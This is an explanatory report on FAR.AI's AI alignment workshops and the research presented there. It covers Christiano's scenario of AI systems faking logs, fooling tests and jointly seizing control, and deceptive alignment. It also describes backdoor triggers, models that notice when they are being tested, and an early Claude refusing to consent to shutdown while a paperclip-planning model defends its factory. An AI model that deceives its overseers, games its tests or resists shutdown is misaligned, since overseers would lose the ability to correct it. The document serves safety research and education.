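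The second step was that they might want to. A system rated on results could flatter its raters, write code that fools their tests, or fake the logs. In the extreme case, it could seize the machines that record its score. If people caught and punished a small offense, the system could learn either to behave or to avoid getting caught, and Christiano didn't know which was more likely. The other route he described was deceptive alignment, the idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

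A listener playing devil's advocate asked why a system would do increasingly dangerous things. Christiano replied that it probably wouldn't, since small offenses are mistakes if people notice them, and a clever system would skip them. This makes the story more coherent but also more worrying, because people would get fewer warnings.

Another listener objected that developers could build a system that treats human feedback as evidence about what people want, rather than as a score to maximize. The system would then gain nothing by faking the feedback, just as you learn nothing about your weight by tampering with the scale. Academics had already studied this idea as "assistance games." Christiano replied that whether this would work depends on what the system assumes at the start and how it interprets the evidence. He admitted that he couldn't give a satisfying answer on the spot.

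The third step explains why many systems might fail together. The other AIs would stop one that rebelled alone, but a rebellion would succeed if enough of them joined in. Christiano compared this to a coup, and thought a war or some other shock could trigger it. Someone asked whether AI might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano said that local failures would be excellent evidence, but that developers might respond by training systems not to repeat that particular behavior. The systems could then learn that a takeover has to be big to work.

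Christiano put the chances of these outcomes at "tens of percent" and called his conclusions speculative. He also predicted that if the problems were real, researchers would probably see clear experimental evidence beforehand, a prediction skeptics could check. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, a forum post that makes a general argument of this kind to ML readers, eventually passed review as an ICLR paper. A comment on the post describes the paper as probably the first of its kind at a major ML conference.

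### Problems an academic could take home

Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, asked much less of the audience. He divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of institutions, and for most of the technical topics he named something a student could start on right away.

One of these was finding trojans, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. A self-driving car might pass every test and then misbehave when it sees a sticky note at a particular spot on a stop sign. Some researchers plant trojans and others try to detect them. Hendrycks offered this as a small version of the treacherous turn that forum readers feared. If researchers can't find bad behavior that other people planted, they are unlikely to find what a very smart AI has hidden. A student can publish a better trojan detector without believing in treacherous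 turns.

He also warned against taking credit for progress that would have happened anyway. A researcher who trains a model on ten times more data will see its safety scores rise along with its other scores. Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to show gains that didn't come from making the model generally smarter. In answer to a question, he conceded that smarter models can be safer, because language models' grasp of common-sense morality had made bizarre misreadings of instructions less of a worry. He said that competition between developers probably mattered more than any technical problem on his list.

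Hendrycks finished with search terms, a course with slides and problem sets, and a source of funding. The National Science Foundation had approved a $20 million call for AI safety proposals the day before, after a year of negotiation and with Cotra's help. That would pay for about 40 projects at the typical size of a computer science grant.

### Barak's case for the medium term

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, gave a short talk called *For both alignment and utility: focus on the medium term*. Three months earlier, he and Ben Edelman had posted *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) on LessWrong. *AI will change the world* questioned the argument, made on LessWrong and similar forums, that AI could take over.

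They argued against the assumption that an AI with long-term goals would easily outcompete everyone else. Seeing further ahead wins chess games, but in business or politics unpredictable events accumulate, so skill at planning helps less the further ahead you look. An AI with a ten-year plan would also have to compete against people using powerful AI tools, which could write code or forecast sales without having goals beyond the current task. If such tools are nearly as useful as systems with long-term goals, developers have little reason to build those systems, and people can judge each piece of work when it's done.

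One reader replied that systems might acquire long-term goals even if developers weren't seeking long-range planning. Barak thought whether short-term training could produce long-term goals was an interesting open question. He liked studying a system's time horizon because it may be easier to define than human values. Edelman conceded that once a system pursues long-term goals, extracting a safe short-term tool from it would probably be extremely hard.

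I think Barak and Cotra's disagreement depends mainly on this. A model that cares only about its current task may still cheat on it, but it has no reason to behave well for years while waiting for a chance to seize control. Cotra's scenario requires a model that cares about later outcomes, and neither side could yet show whether ordinary training would produce one. Barak has since joined OpenAI's alignment team while keeping his Harvard post.

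### Are smarter systems less coherent?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google Brain, challenged another assumption by arguing that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips has to be intelligent, but it also has to want the same thing consistently. Humans are the most intelligent animals, and they procrastinate, contradict themselves and change their minds. Nine days after the workshop, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) published an essay making the same claim, which he called the hot mess theory.

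He tested it with the help of 14 scientists he knew. Four listed AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions, 60 in total. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how far their behavior fits a single consistent set of goals. He hid his hypothesis from them, and nobody ranked both qualities. Within living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities that the first group thought smarter were the ones that the second thought less coherent.

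Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the survey was small, that its respondents were like-minded, and that they disagreed widely about coherence. He suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of a crow's reasons. He also noted that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. If an AI becomes ten times as capable but applies half as large a share of its ability to its goal, it still gets five times as much done.

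Forum readers focused on this last problem. Some commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the argument was obviously wrong, since an incoherent agent can still harm a weaker one. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, found the essay reasonable but too weak to support its conclusion, and suggested asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings. I think these readers were right about the danger, but Sohl-Dickstein had a good reply to the fear of a sudden betrayal. He argued that if AI systems are a mess, people should be able to see that at every stage of development.

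He eventually got better data. By 2026 he was at Anthropic and a senior author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors in two:

error = bias² + variance

If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

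They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer series of actions, like longer reasoning, were linked to more inconsistent errors. This is partly because models think longer about hard questions. But even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence. This suggests rambling is partly a symptom of confusion, as it may have been in the fruit-counting tests by Gema and colleagues.

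The results for model size support the original theory much less strongly. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they tended to be less coherent, but that trend was noisy. On one set of science questions, incoherence was nearly the same at every size, though the larger models got more answers right.

Hägele and colleagues published the study at ICLR in 2026. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal, and that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals therefore matters more. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong critique, objects that the study measures incoherence as a fraction of total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly accurate, yet nearly all of its error counts as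 incoherence. A rock would be perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. One commenter on the post added that the 2023 survey had mixed at least two meanings of coherence. Another gave the example of Google, which is surely less coherent but far more powerful than when it had ten employees.

The critique also objects that the study assumes models are not deceptive. A model playing the training game, as described in Cotra's talk, would try to answer these questions correctly, so its deception would produce hardly any measurable error, either as bias or as variance.

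## The workshops held beside machine-learning conferences

FAR.AI hosted its first Alignment Workshop in New Orleans on December 10 and 11, 2023, ten months after the San Francisco meeting. More than 10,000 ML researchers were coming to the city for NeurIPS, which was about to start. Professors who would not have traveled just for an alignment workshop could attend by arriving a day or two early, with a grant or an employer already paying for the flight.

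FAR.AI has held six more workshops since then, four of them beside major conferences. The dates in the table come from FAR.AI's *Past Events* page, and the sizes and themes come from its reports on each workshop.

| Workshop | Date | Conference | Participants | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | December 10–11, 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 | Oversight, interpretability, robustness, governance |
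| Vienna | July 21, 2024 | ICML | 129 | Safety guarantees, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities |
| Bay Area | October 24–25, 2024 | None | 160 | Evaluation, robustness, interpretability, governance |
| Singapore | April 23, 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 | Robustness, security, governance |
| San Diego | December 1–2, 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 | Safety cases, benchmarks, cybersecurity, interpretability |
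| London | March 2–3, 2026 | None | Over 200 | Safety standards, evaluation, oversight, governance |
| Seoul | July 6, 2026 | ICML | Nearly 200 | Measurement, reliability, downloadable models, regulation |

The two workshops that weren't held beside a conference were close to large groups of safety researchers. The Bay Area workshop took place in Santa Cruz, within driving distance of Berkeley and the San Francisco AI companies. In London, eight of the 34 speakers worked at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there. FAR.AI doesn't hold a workshop beside every NeurIPS. It held none beside the 2024 conference, and its *Events* page lists none beside the 2026 one. The next Alignment Workshop is in San Francisco in April 2027.

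The workshops have dense programs. The New Orleans workshop had a keynote, 12 full talks and 25 lightning talks, according to Tan. FAR.AI reported in *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) that the Singapore workshop had more than 40 presentations in one day, including 20 five-minute talks. Some speakers also hold office hours, where people can ask questions that didn't fit into the session.

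The evening socials are more open than the talks. More than 500 people came to the New Orleans social, over three times as many as attended the talks. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports that about 250 people came to the Vienna social and nearly 100 returned the next day for an "unconference", a looser meeting with 18 lightning talks and five discussion sessions. FAR.AI therefore met many more researchers than it invited, though the others mostly got conversation rather than the program.

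Gleave's talk in New Orleans, *AGI Safety*, was mostly about risks and research directions, but a few times he told the audience to talk to someone in the room whose work he had just mentioned. At the end, he said FAR.AI was hiring and asked for referrals.

### Getting in, and talking to people

The main sessions are by invitation, but anyone can request an invitation. In its *Events Expression of Interest Form*, FAR.AI asks applicants what they want to learn, whether they already do AI safety research, and what stops them from doing more. A link to their publications is "highly preferred". FAR.AI warns applicants not to expect a reply.

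*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a blog post by an attendee, describes the London workshop. The writer had worked in physics and then in industry before joining a fellowship in Cambridge, England, to move into AI safety. About 15% of the fellows who applied for the workshop got in, even though the fellowship itself had accepted fewer than 1% of its applicants.

FAR.AI gave everyone an app that listed the other attendees and let them book meetings. Invitations began arriving before the workshop started, and the writer had three or four scheduled one-to-ones a day, plus a discussion group on interpretability and many chats over coffee.

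The writer was studying "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A model might lose the knowledge or just stop showing it in its answers. The writer wanted to look inside models to tell which had happened, and asked nearly everyone why most researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, rather than its weights, which stay the same whatever the input. Some people defended activations, but the writer was helped more by others who asked exactly what the writer was trying to find out.

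Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then criticized the project as if reviewing a paper. Another attendee suggested working together after the fellowship. The writer got a lot from two days but had already decided to work on AI safety, so the post is better evidence that the workshops help newcomers than that they persuade skeptical professors.

The writer found the conversations more valuable than the talks, which makes the workshops hard to judge from outside. FAR.AI puts most of the talks online, but the rules for the *London Alignment Workshop* kept everything else off the record unless a participant agreed otherwise.

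### Bengio's two doors

In New Orleans, FAR.AI organized the program around oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance. Oversight here means telling an AI system what good behavior is. Gleave explained that robustness is no use without oversight, because a robust system with the wrong instructions will reliably do the wrong thing.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and professor at the University of Montreal, gave the keynote. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) asked how an AI system could quantify the risk of an action before taking it. His example was a robot facing two doors, with two theories that fit everything it has seen. If the first is true, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. If the second is true, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right.

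Suppose the two theories are equally likely. A robot that picks one and trusts it will choose the second theory half the time and go left for the cake. The first theory is true in half of those cases, so people die 25% of the time. A robot that remembers both theories goes right and kills nobody, but it sometimes misses the cake.

Ordinary training tends to produce the first kind of robot, since it settles on one explanation of the data even when others fit just as well. Bengio wanted to calculate the danger by averaging over all of them:

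P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

The second factor is the probability that a theory is right, given everything the system has observed. If the total is above some threshold, the system does not act.

There are far too many theories to add up. The standard method is to take a random walk among theories, favoring the likelier ones, but the walk can get stuck near the first good theory it reaches. Bengio proposed training a neural network to predict where the other good ones are. If three good theories sit at three corners of a rectangle, the network could predict a fourth at the remaining corner.

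Bengio's group trains such a network with a neat trick. For any single theory, it is fairly easy to compute a score R, the theory's probability before seeing the data times how well it predicts the data. The hard part is S, the total of R over all theories. The network learns to guess both S and the probability π of each theory, and training penalizes it whenever this equation fails:

π(theory) × S = R(theory)

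Suppose there are only three theories, with scores of 6, 3 and 1. Because their probabilities must add up to 1, the equation holds for all three only if S is 10 and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network that satisfies the equation for every theory must therefore have found the right total, although it never added up the scores. If this works at scale, training with more computing power makes the estimate of danger more accurate. Bengio contrasted this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where more computing power can make a system better at exploiting mistakes in its reward.

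Bengio acknowledged that the network might miss the correct theory, so he offered a weaker guarantee. If it covered every theory that people have written down, it would at least avoid actions that some human could have recognized as outrageously dangerous. Averaging can also hide a catastrophe that only one theory predicts. If that theory has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the system goes ahead. Bengio suggested searching specifically for a plausible theory that predicts disaster. So far, his group had tried the method only on small problems, such as working out which variables cause which.

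Audience members challenged Bengio's technical claims, including his example of an AI that learns that people press a key to reward it and therefore seizes the keyboard. A listener, apparently Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who also spoke at the workshop, objected that a system that treats feedback as evidence has no reason to fake it. Christiano had heard the same objection in February. Bengio answered that Michael Cohen, whose paper he had cited, had an argument that even such a system could settle on the wrong hypothesis. An MIT student working on a rival method said that some colleagues there doubted the neural networks would cope with kinds of evidence they hadn't trained on. Bengio thought they would, because neural networks are good at generalizing to new cases, but neither side had the experiments to settle the question.

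Cohen later wrote a 2024 paper with Bengio and five others on the keynote's main question. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* ends with the problems that must still be solved before the theory can be turned into a working guardrail.

In the keynote, Bengio also imagined an "AI pure scientist" that comes up with good explanations but never acts. In 2023 he called this idea incomplete, since fighting off a rogue AI would probably take an AI that can act. He devoted his 2025 keynote in San Diego to the idea, by then called Scientist AI. In Seoul, Iulian Serban of LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, explained how such a system would handle a Reddit post claiming that vaccines cause autism. It would record that somebody made the claim, not that the claim is true. Serban admitted that the design assumes intelligence can exist without goals, which nobody has proved.

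### Which texts taught the model that?

Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, had been working at Anthropic with two of his students. In New Orleans, he presented *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023), in which he described asking an early version of Claude whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, and said it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse wanted to know which of its training texts were responsible for that answer.

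The obvious method is to remove a text, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of texts. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the answer would shift if a text z counted slightly more in training:

influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error in predicting the text, and its gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the text pushes each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in each direction. The function f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∇f measures how much each parameter affects it. For a toy model with one parameter, let ∇f be 2, H be 4 and ∇L(z) be −1. The influence is then −2 × ¼ × −1 = 0.5, so giving the text more weight makes the answer more likely.

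For a real model, H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 50 billion parameters has an H with more than 10²¹ entries. Earlier researchers had managed models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. Grosse's team reached 50 billion by using an approximation from work on training algorithms.

The researchers still had to choose which texts to check. They first checked those that shared the most words with the question, but this missed the most interesting cases, where the text and the question shared only ideas. So they searched about 10 million unfiltered passages and compressed the calculations enough to handle 50 questions at once.

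One of the top passages for the shutdown answer was science fiction in which the computer HAL expressed loneliness. The next was about a man in a desert who was trying to stay alive but was too weak to crawl, and it didn't mention AI. The model seemed to have learned a general notion of wanting to survive.

The team also asked the model to think like a superintelligent agent and plan how to make a large number of paper clips. It proposed building a huge factory and defending it from anyone who tried to shut it down. Asking about staplers didn't produce this kind of answer. Many of the 20 most influential texts were LessWrong posts or similar articles, and a large share discussed the old thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paper clips, so the model had learned how a dangerous AI is supposed to talk from texts warning about one.

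Larger models were influenced by more relevant texts. For a school math problem about selling clips, the most influential text for a model with 800 million parameters just repeated the word "clips". For the 50-billion-parameter model, it was a worked solution to a similar problem. Large models also generalized across languages. When the team translated the shutdown question into Korean and Turkish, the English texts had almost no influence on the smallest model, but they influenced the largest as much as they did for the English question.

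The most testable finding was about word order. The team invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training text that stated this in the same order strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the sentence, even when the wording differed. Text that named Pfaff before the presidency had no more influence than his name alone. Owain Evans, who spoke that morning, had worked with a group that checked this by training GPT-3 on made-up facts. The model could complete the facts in the order it was trained on, but did no better than chance in the reverse order. Researchers now call this the reversal curse.

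That confirmation is important because the method relies on rough approximations. The basic formula assumes that training has a single best solution, which isn't true of neural networks. Grosse had also studied only the first stage of training, on general text, and thought scheming was more likely to come from the later stages. Grosse, Bae and colleagues had already posted the work in August 2023, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, but the workshop put it in front of academics who could use it. Grosse still supervises new researchers on the method at MATS.

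### From research directions to measurements

In 2023 most speakers proposed problems to work on. In the summer of 2024, Nicholas Carlini told the Vienna audience that this wasn't enough. He said researchers had written thousands of papers on adversarial attacks in ten years but had made little progress. He asked alignment researchers to choose their problems carefully, find good ways to evaluate solutions, and "please learn from our mistakes". This message is uncomfortable for FAR.AI because adversarial robustness is the best example of a safety problem that many academics took up.

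By the San Diego workshop in December 2025, more of the talks were about how to tell whether anything works. Anka Reuel of Stanford had compiled 46 good practices for AI benchmarks and found that many popular ones fall short. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists three recurring faults: poor documentation, no way of separating real differences from noise, and questions that don't match the ability they are supposed to measure. Reuel's example was GPQA, a science test that companies cite as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel argued that its 448 multiple-choice questions, which cover three subjects, don't really test reasoning.

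A model that would get 87% right on an endless supply of such questions could score anywhere from about 84% to 90% on 448 of them by chance, so a company that announces a two-point lead may have no real lead. Reuel pointed out that governments use benchmarks too. The EU's AI Act lets regulators consider them when deciding which models pose a systemic risk and need stricter rules.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, a problem that better questions can't fix. The rate was 1 to 2% for one Anthropic model and 20.6% for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning. In San Francisco, Cotra had used hypothetical graphs to explain why this would ruin safety tests. Less than three years later, Hobbhahn could cite actual measurements, though they showed only that models notice tests,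 not that they plot to pass them.

In its report *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI made measurement the main theme, though it acknowledged that the day could look like a survey of unrelated problems. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton argued that AI developers should follow aviation and nuclear engineering, which never approve a system on the basis of a single accuracy score. He measures the consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety of AI agents. On his benchmarks, accuracy had risen steadily over recent generations of models, while reliability had barely changed. The models handled faulty tools well, but rewording a request could still make them fail.

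Gleave, on the same panel, called for a standard that would give more than 99% confidence that a system is safe. He said that serious failures are too rare for testing to reveal much. The arithmetic supports him, since being 95% sure that an agent deletes a company's database less than once in 1,000 tasks requires watching it complete about 3,000 tasks without doing so. For once in a million, it takes about three million tasks, and testing has to start again with each new version. He therefore proposed building systems from parts that engineers can test separately. He had made a similar case in London, comparing AI with civil engineering and arguing that companies can't hold each other to a standard that doesn't exist.

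Noam Brown of OpenAI gave what was probably the most practical talk in Seoul. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-5.5 scored 82% and the model before it scored 79%, yet users found the new model much better. The scores were close because the older model had used far more thinking time. Brown showed the larger gap between them by plotting each model's score against its thinking time.

In data from the UK's AI Security Institute, the newest models were still improving after tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure text. Testers therefore can't easily avoid this problem by letting every model think until its score stops rising. A test that allows little thinking could clear a model that becomes dangerous when somebody pays for it to think longer. Brown proposes testing at several token budgets and extrapolating the curve of scores. That is much better than a single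 score, but it assumes that the curve continues smoothly, and the later work on inverse scaling found tasks where more thinking makes answers worse.

Some people at the workshops questioned the field's evidence. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford compared research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, as FAR.AI reported in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). He thought that circular methods might be misleading researchers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind complained that much theoretical work on alignment ignores how companies train models. He asked theorists for testable predictions and solutions that don't cost too much to run, much as ML reviewers had in 2022.

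### Who gives the talks

Academics make up a smaller share of the speakers than they used to. The table compares the 35 speakers on FAR.AI's *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* page with the 34 in its London report.

| Main employer | New Orleans, 2023 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 21 (60%) | 12 (35%) |
| Company | 8 (23%) | 9 (26%) |
| Nonprofit | 6 (17%) | 8 (24%) |
| Government | 0 | 5 (15%) |

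The New Orleans page doesn't list employers, so those figures rely on where each speaker was known to work at the time. Several people had two jobs, and the counts could be off by a few. But academics went from a clear majority in New Orleans to only the largest of four groups in London, and that drop is too big to be explained by how speakers were classified.

The absence of a conference in London doesn't explain it, because the Seoul workshop was held beside ICML, and 8 of the 24 speakers in FAR.AI's report came from universities and 9 from nonprofits. Officials had also joined the program by then. The speakers in London included people from the EU's AI Office and the UK institute, and the speakers in Seoul included the head of Korea's institute.

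Part of the change comes from academics taking jobs outside universities. Dragan spoke in New Orleans as a Berkeley professor and then became head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, while keeping her Berkeley post. Bengio now works at LawZero as well as in Montreal. When such speakers return, they count as non-academics or as half an academic. The figures also cover only speakers. Professors may still have filled the audience, where FAR.AI would have the best chance of interesting them in a new problem.

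Academics still help choose the program. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists a committee of two professors, one at KAIST in South Korea and one at Fudan University in China. Kimin Lee, the KAIST professor, gave a lightning talk at the earlier Bay Area workshop, which FAR.AI described in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Grosse helped plan the San Diego workshop two years after speaking at the one in New Orleans, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop*.

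Some of the praise on FAR.AI's website comes from members of the workshops' program committees, so it is not fully independent, though it may well be sincere. Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who served on the Vienna committee, called the Alignment Workshop the most productive academic event, for its length, that he had attended. Dragan, who served on the Bay Area committee, called it her "go-to event in alignment".

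### What a workshop costs, and one closer to campus

Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop. If that was the only funding, it comes to about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants, including their share of an evening party for more than 500. The whole grant would pay for one American doctoral student for about 20 months. So the workshop could be a good use of the money even if it changed only a few people's minds, provided those people wouldn't have changed their minds anyway.

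In 2026 FAR.AI also took a workshop to academics where they worked. It and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local nonprofit, arranged a one-day event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on September 28 for researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities. The announcement, *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, listed research talks, panels and small discussion groups, with places by invitation or application.

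The Cambridge workshop had a more direct aim than the Alignment Workshops. FAR.AI wanted to show promising researchers specific open problems they could work on and help them find mentors and collaborators. It invited doctoral students and postdocs as well as faculty. It also hoped to attract economists and political scientists and to hold the meeting regularly. People who work a few minutes apart can keep meeting after the workshop, whereas those who meet the day before NeurIPS usually fly home to different cities a week later.

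## The Guaranteed Safe AI workshop and its position paper

On April 19, 2024, FAR.AI held a workshop in Berkeley for scientists who had "independently converged" on the idea that AI systems should come with numerical safety guarantees, according to its event page, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024). The page also credits the workshop with a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which FAR.AI dates to May 9.

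The workshop is more directly tied to a paper by professors than any other FAR.AI meeting. Ten of the paper's 17 authors are professors, including Bengio; Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley; Clark Barrett at Stanford; Joseph Halpern at Cornell; Jeannette Wing at Columbia; and Max Tegmark and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT.

### A tank that must not overflow

Developers mostly judge an AI system's safety by testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues think this isn't enough for powerful systems, because testers can miss a failure and a deceptive system could pass the tests. They would rather follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

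Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the chance of failure.

Suppose a neural network controls the drain of a water tank 100 centimeters deep. It reads the water level once a minute and decides whether to open the drain. The specification requires that the chance of an overflow during a ten-hour day stay below one in a million.

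In the world model, the water rises by at most 3 centimeters a minute, and the tank starts the day below 90. Opening the drain brings the level back below 90 within a minute. But the drain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to open in any minute, whatever happened in the minutes before.

The verifier first has to prove that the network orders the drain open at every reading of 90 or more. A tester could try thousands of readings and still miss a strange failure at 94.37. The verifier then works out what an overflow would take. If the level is just under 90 at one reading, it can be just under 93 at the next, when the network first orders the drain open. One failure lets the water reach nearly 96, a second nearly 99, and a third nearly 102. So an overflow takes three failures in a row, and a ten-hour day has 600 minutes in which such a run could begin:

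P(overflow in a day) ≤ 600 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.0000006

That is 0.6 in a million, so the controller passes. To show this with testing alone would take about three million days without an overflow, or more than 8,000 years, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures of AI agents.

The network can remain a black box. Co-author Nora Ammann described the three components as a "verification gate" in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The AI proposes an action or a way of choosing actions, and it can affect the world only if the proposal passes. The gate limits what the AI can do through its channels to the outside world, whereas earlier proposals for containing AI aimed to limit the channels themselves, for example by letting it only answer questions.

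The proof is correct, but it applies only to the tank in the model, where drain failures are independent. Suppose that leaves cause the failures in the real tank, and a blocked drain stays blocked. The guarantee is then worthless, because the drain has a 45% chance of blocking at some point in the day, after which the tank will overflow if water keeps coming in.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an unreliable model weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

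(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the tank, n is 600. Even if the model has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the formula allows a risk of about 6 in 10,000 per day. That is a thousand times the risk in the proof, so nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

A mistake in the specification is harder to notice. A controller that leaves the drain open forever would pass, because the specification doesn't require the tank to hold any water.

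### How strong a guarantee

The paper places each component on a scale of how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the two ends of each scale and a level in between.

| Component | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
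| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical rule that relies on neural networks to recognize things such as harm | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also examine the system's internal state | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The tank's specification is at level 3, a hand-written rule about one limited property. Its verifier is at level 9, which is like level 10 but doesn't require a short proof. A system can also mix levels, for example by using a very strict model of its own sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

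Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where testers at least know how much they have left unchecked. But their definition of Guaranteed Safe AI also allows an asymptotic guarantee, which means only that an estimate of the risk approaches the right answer as computing power grows. Bengio's method of averaging over theories, from the New Orleans keynote, is meant to provide this kind of guarantee. It could still be very useful, but it doesn't establish how wrong the estimate might be today, which the operator of a dangerous machine needs to know.

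Other authors wanted much stronger guarantees. In *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk on FAR.AI's website, Tegmark (2023) said that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, however clever the adversary. The name "Guaranteed Safe AI" covers guarantees of very different strength.

### What the workshop added

The idea predated the workshop. In October 2022, Berkeley hosted a National Science Foundation workshop on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. Russell gave the overview of AI safety, and Seshia gave the overview of formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving things about programs. CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* (2022), a page from Russell's research center, says the participants were to write a research plan that might lead to up to $40 million in grants.

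That December, software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple posted a related plan on the Alignment Forum. The position paper also thanks Eric Drexler for a February 2023 forum post about building AI from separate parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023) called provable safety the only path to controlled AGI.

Two months later, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where they realized how similar their plans were. The position paper calls this realization a "key causal factor" in its creation. In February 2024, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a research program for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research. Its plan already included a world model, a specification and a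 proof checker. FAR.AI held its workshop two months later.

A draft almost certainly existed before April 19, since seventeen people could hardly have planned, written and agreed on such a long paper in 20 days. Ben Goldhaber, another author, told The Cognitive Revolution about a series of workshops for creating the paper, and the Berkeley meeting may have been only one of them.

FAR.AI contributed mainly by organizing the paper's authors. Goldhaber directed its shared office from mid-2023 to early 2025, according to its profile of *Ben Goldhaber*, and he led the project's coordination with Ammann, who worked for another nonprofit. FAR.AI took up guaranteed safe AI as an agenda to incubate, and Goldhaber hoped that explaining how these researchers' plans resembled and differed from each other would help the field grow.

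The paper does this well. Its central examples are seven existing research plans by its own authors, dating back to 2020, which it places on common scales. The workshop probably helped the authors settle those scales and the shared definition, and it may have sped up publication. But it does not deserve credit for getting these professors interested in the problem. A paper like this might well have appeared without FAR.AI, though perhaps later or with fewer authors.

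The workshop gave FAR.AI a new theme to present to other researchers. Tan reported that Guaranteed Safe AI was one of the main subjects in Vienna that July.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, whom the authors had thanked for feedback on the paper, was one of its best-known critics. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, he argued that the framework moves the problem around without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

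*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) explained why formal proofs are hard to match to the real world. A proof needs a complete set of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have one. Even with complete rules, software would struggle to get data accurate enough to apply them. Dickson concluded that people should be extremely skeptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

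Some people who are far more worried about AI agree. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but a page on its website titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No". It says a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, since people might be wrong about how the world works.

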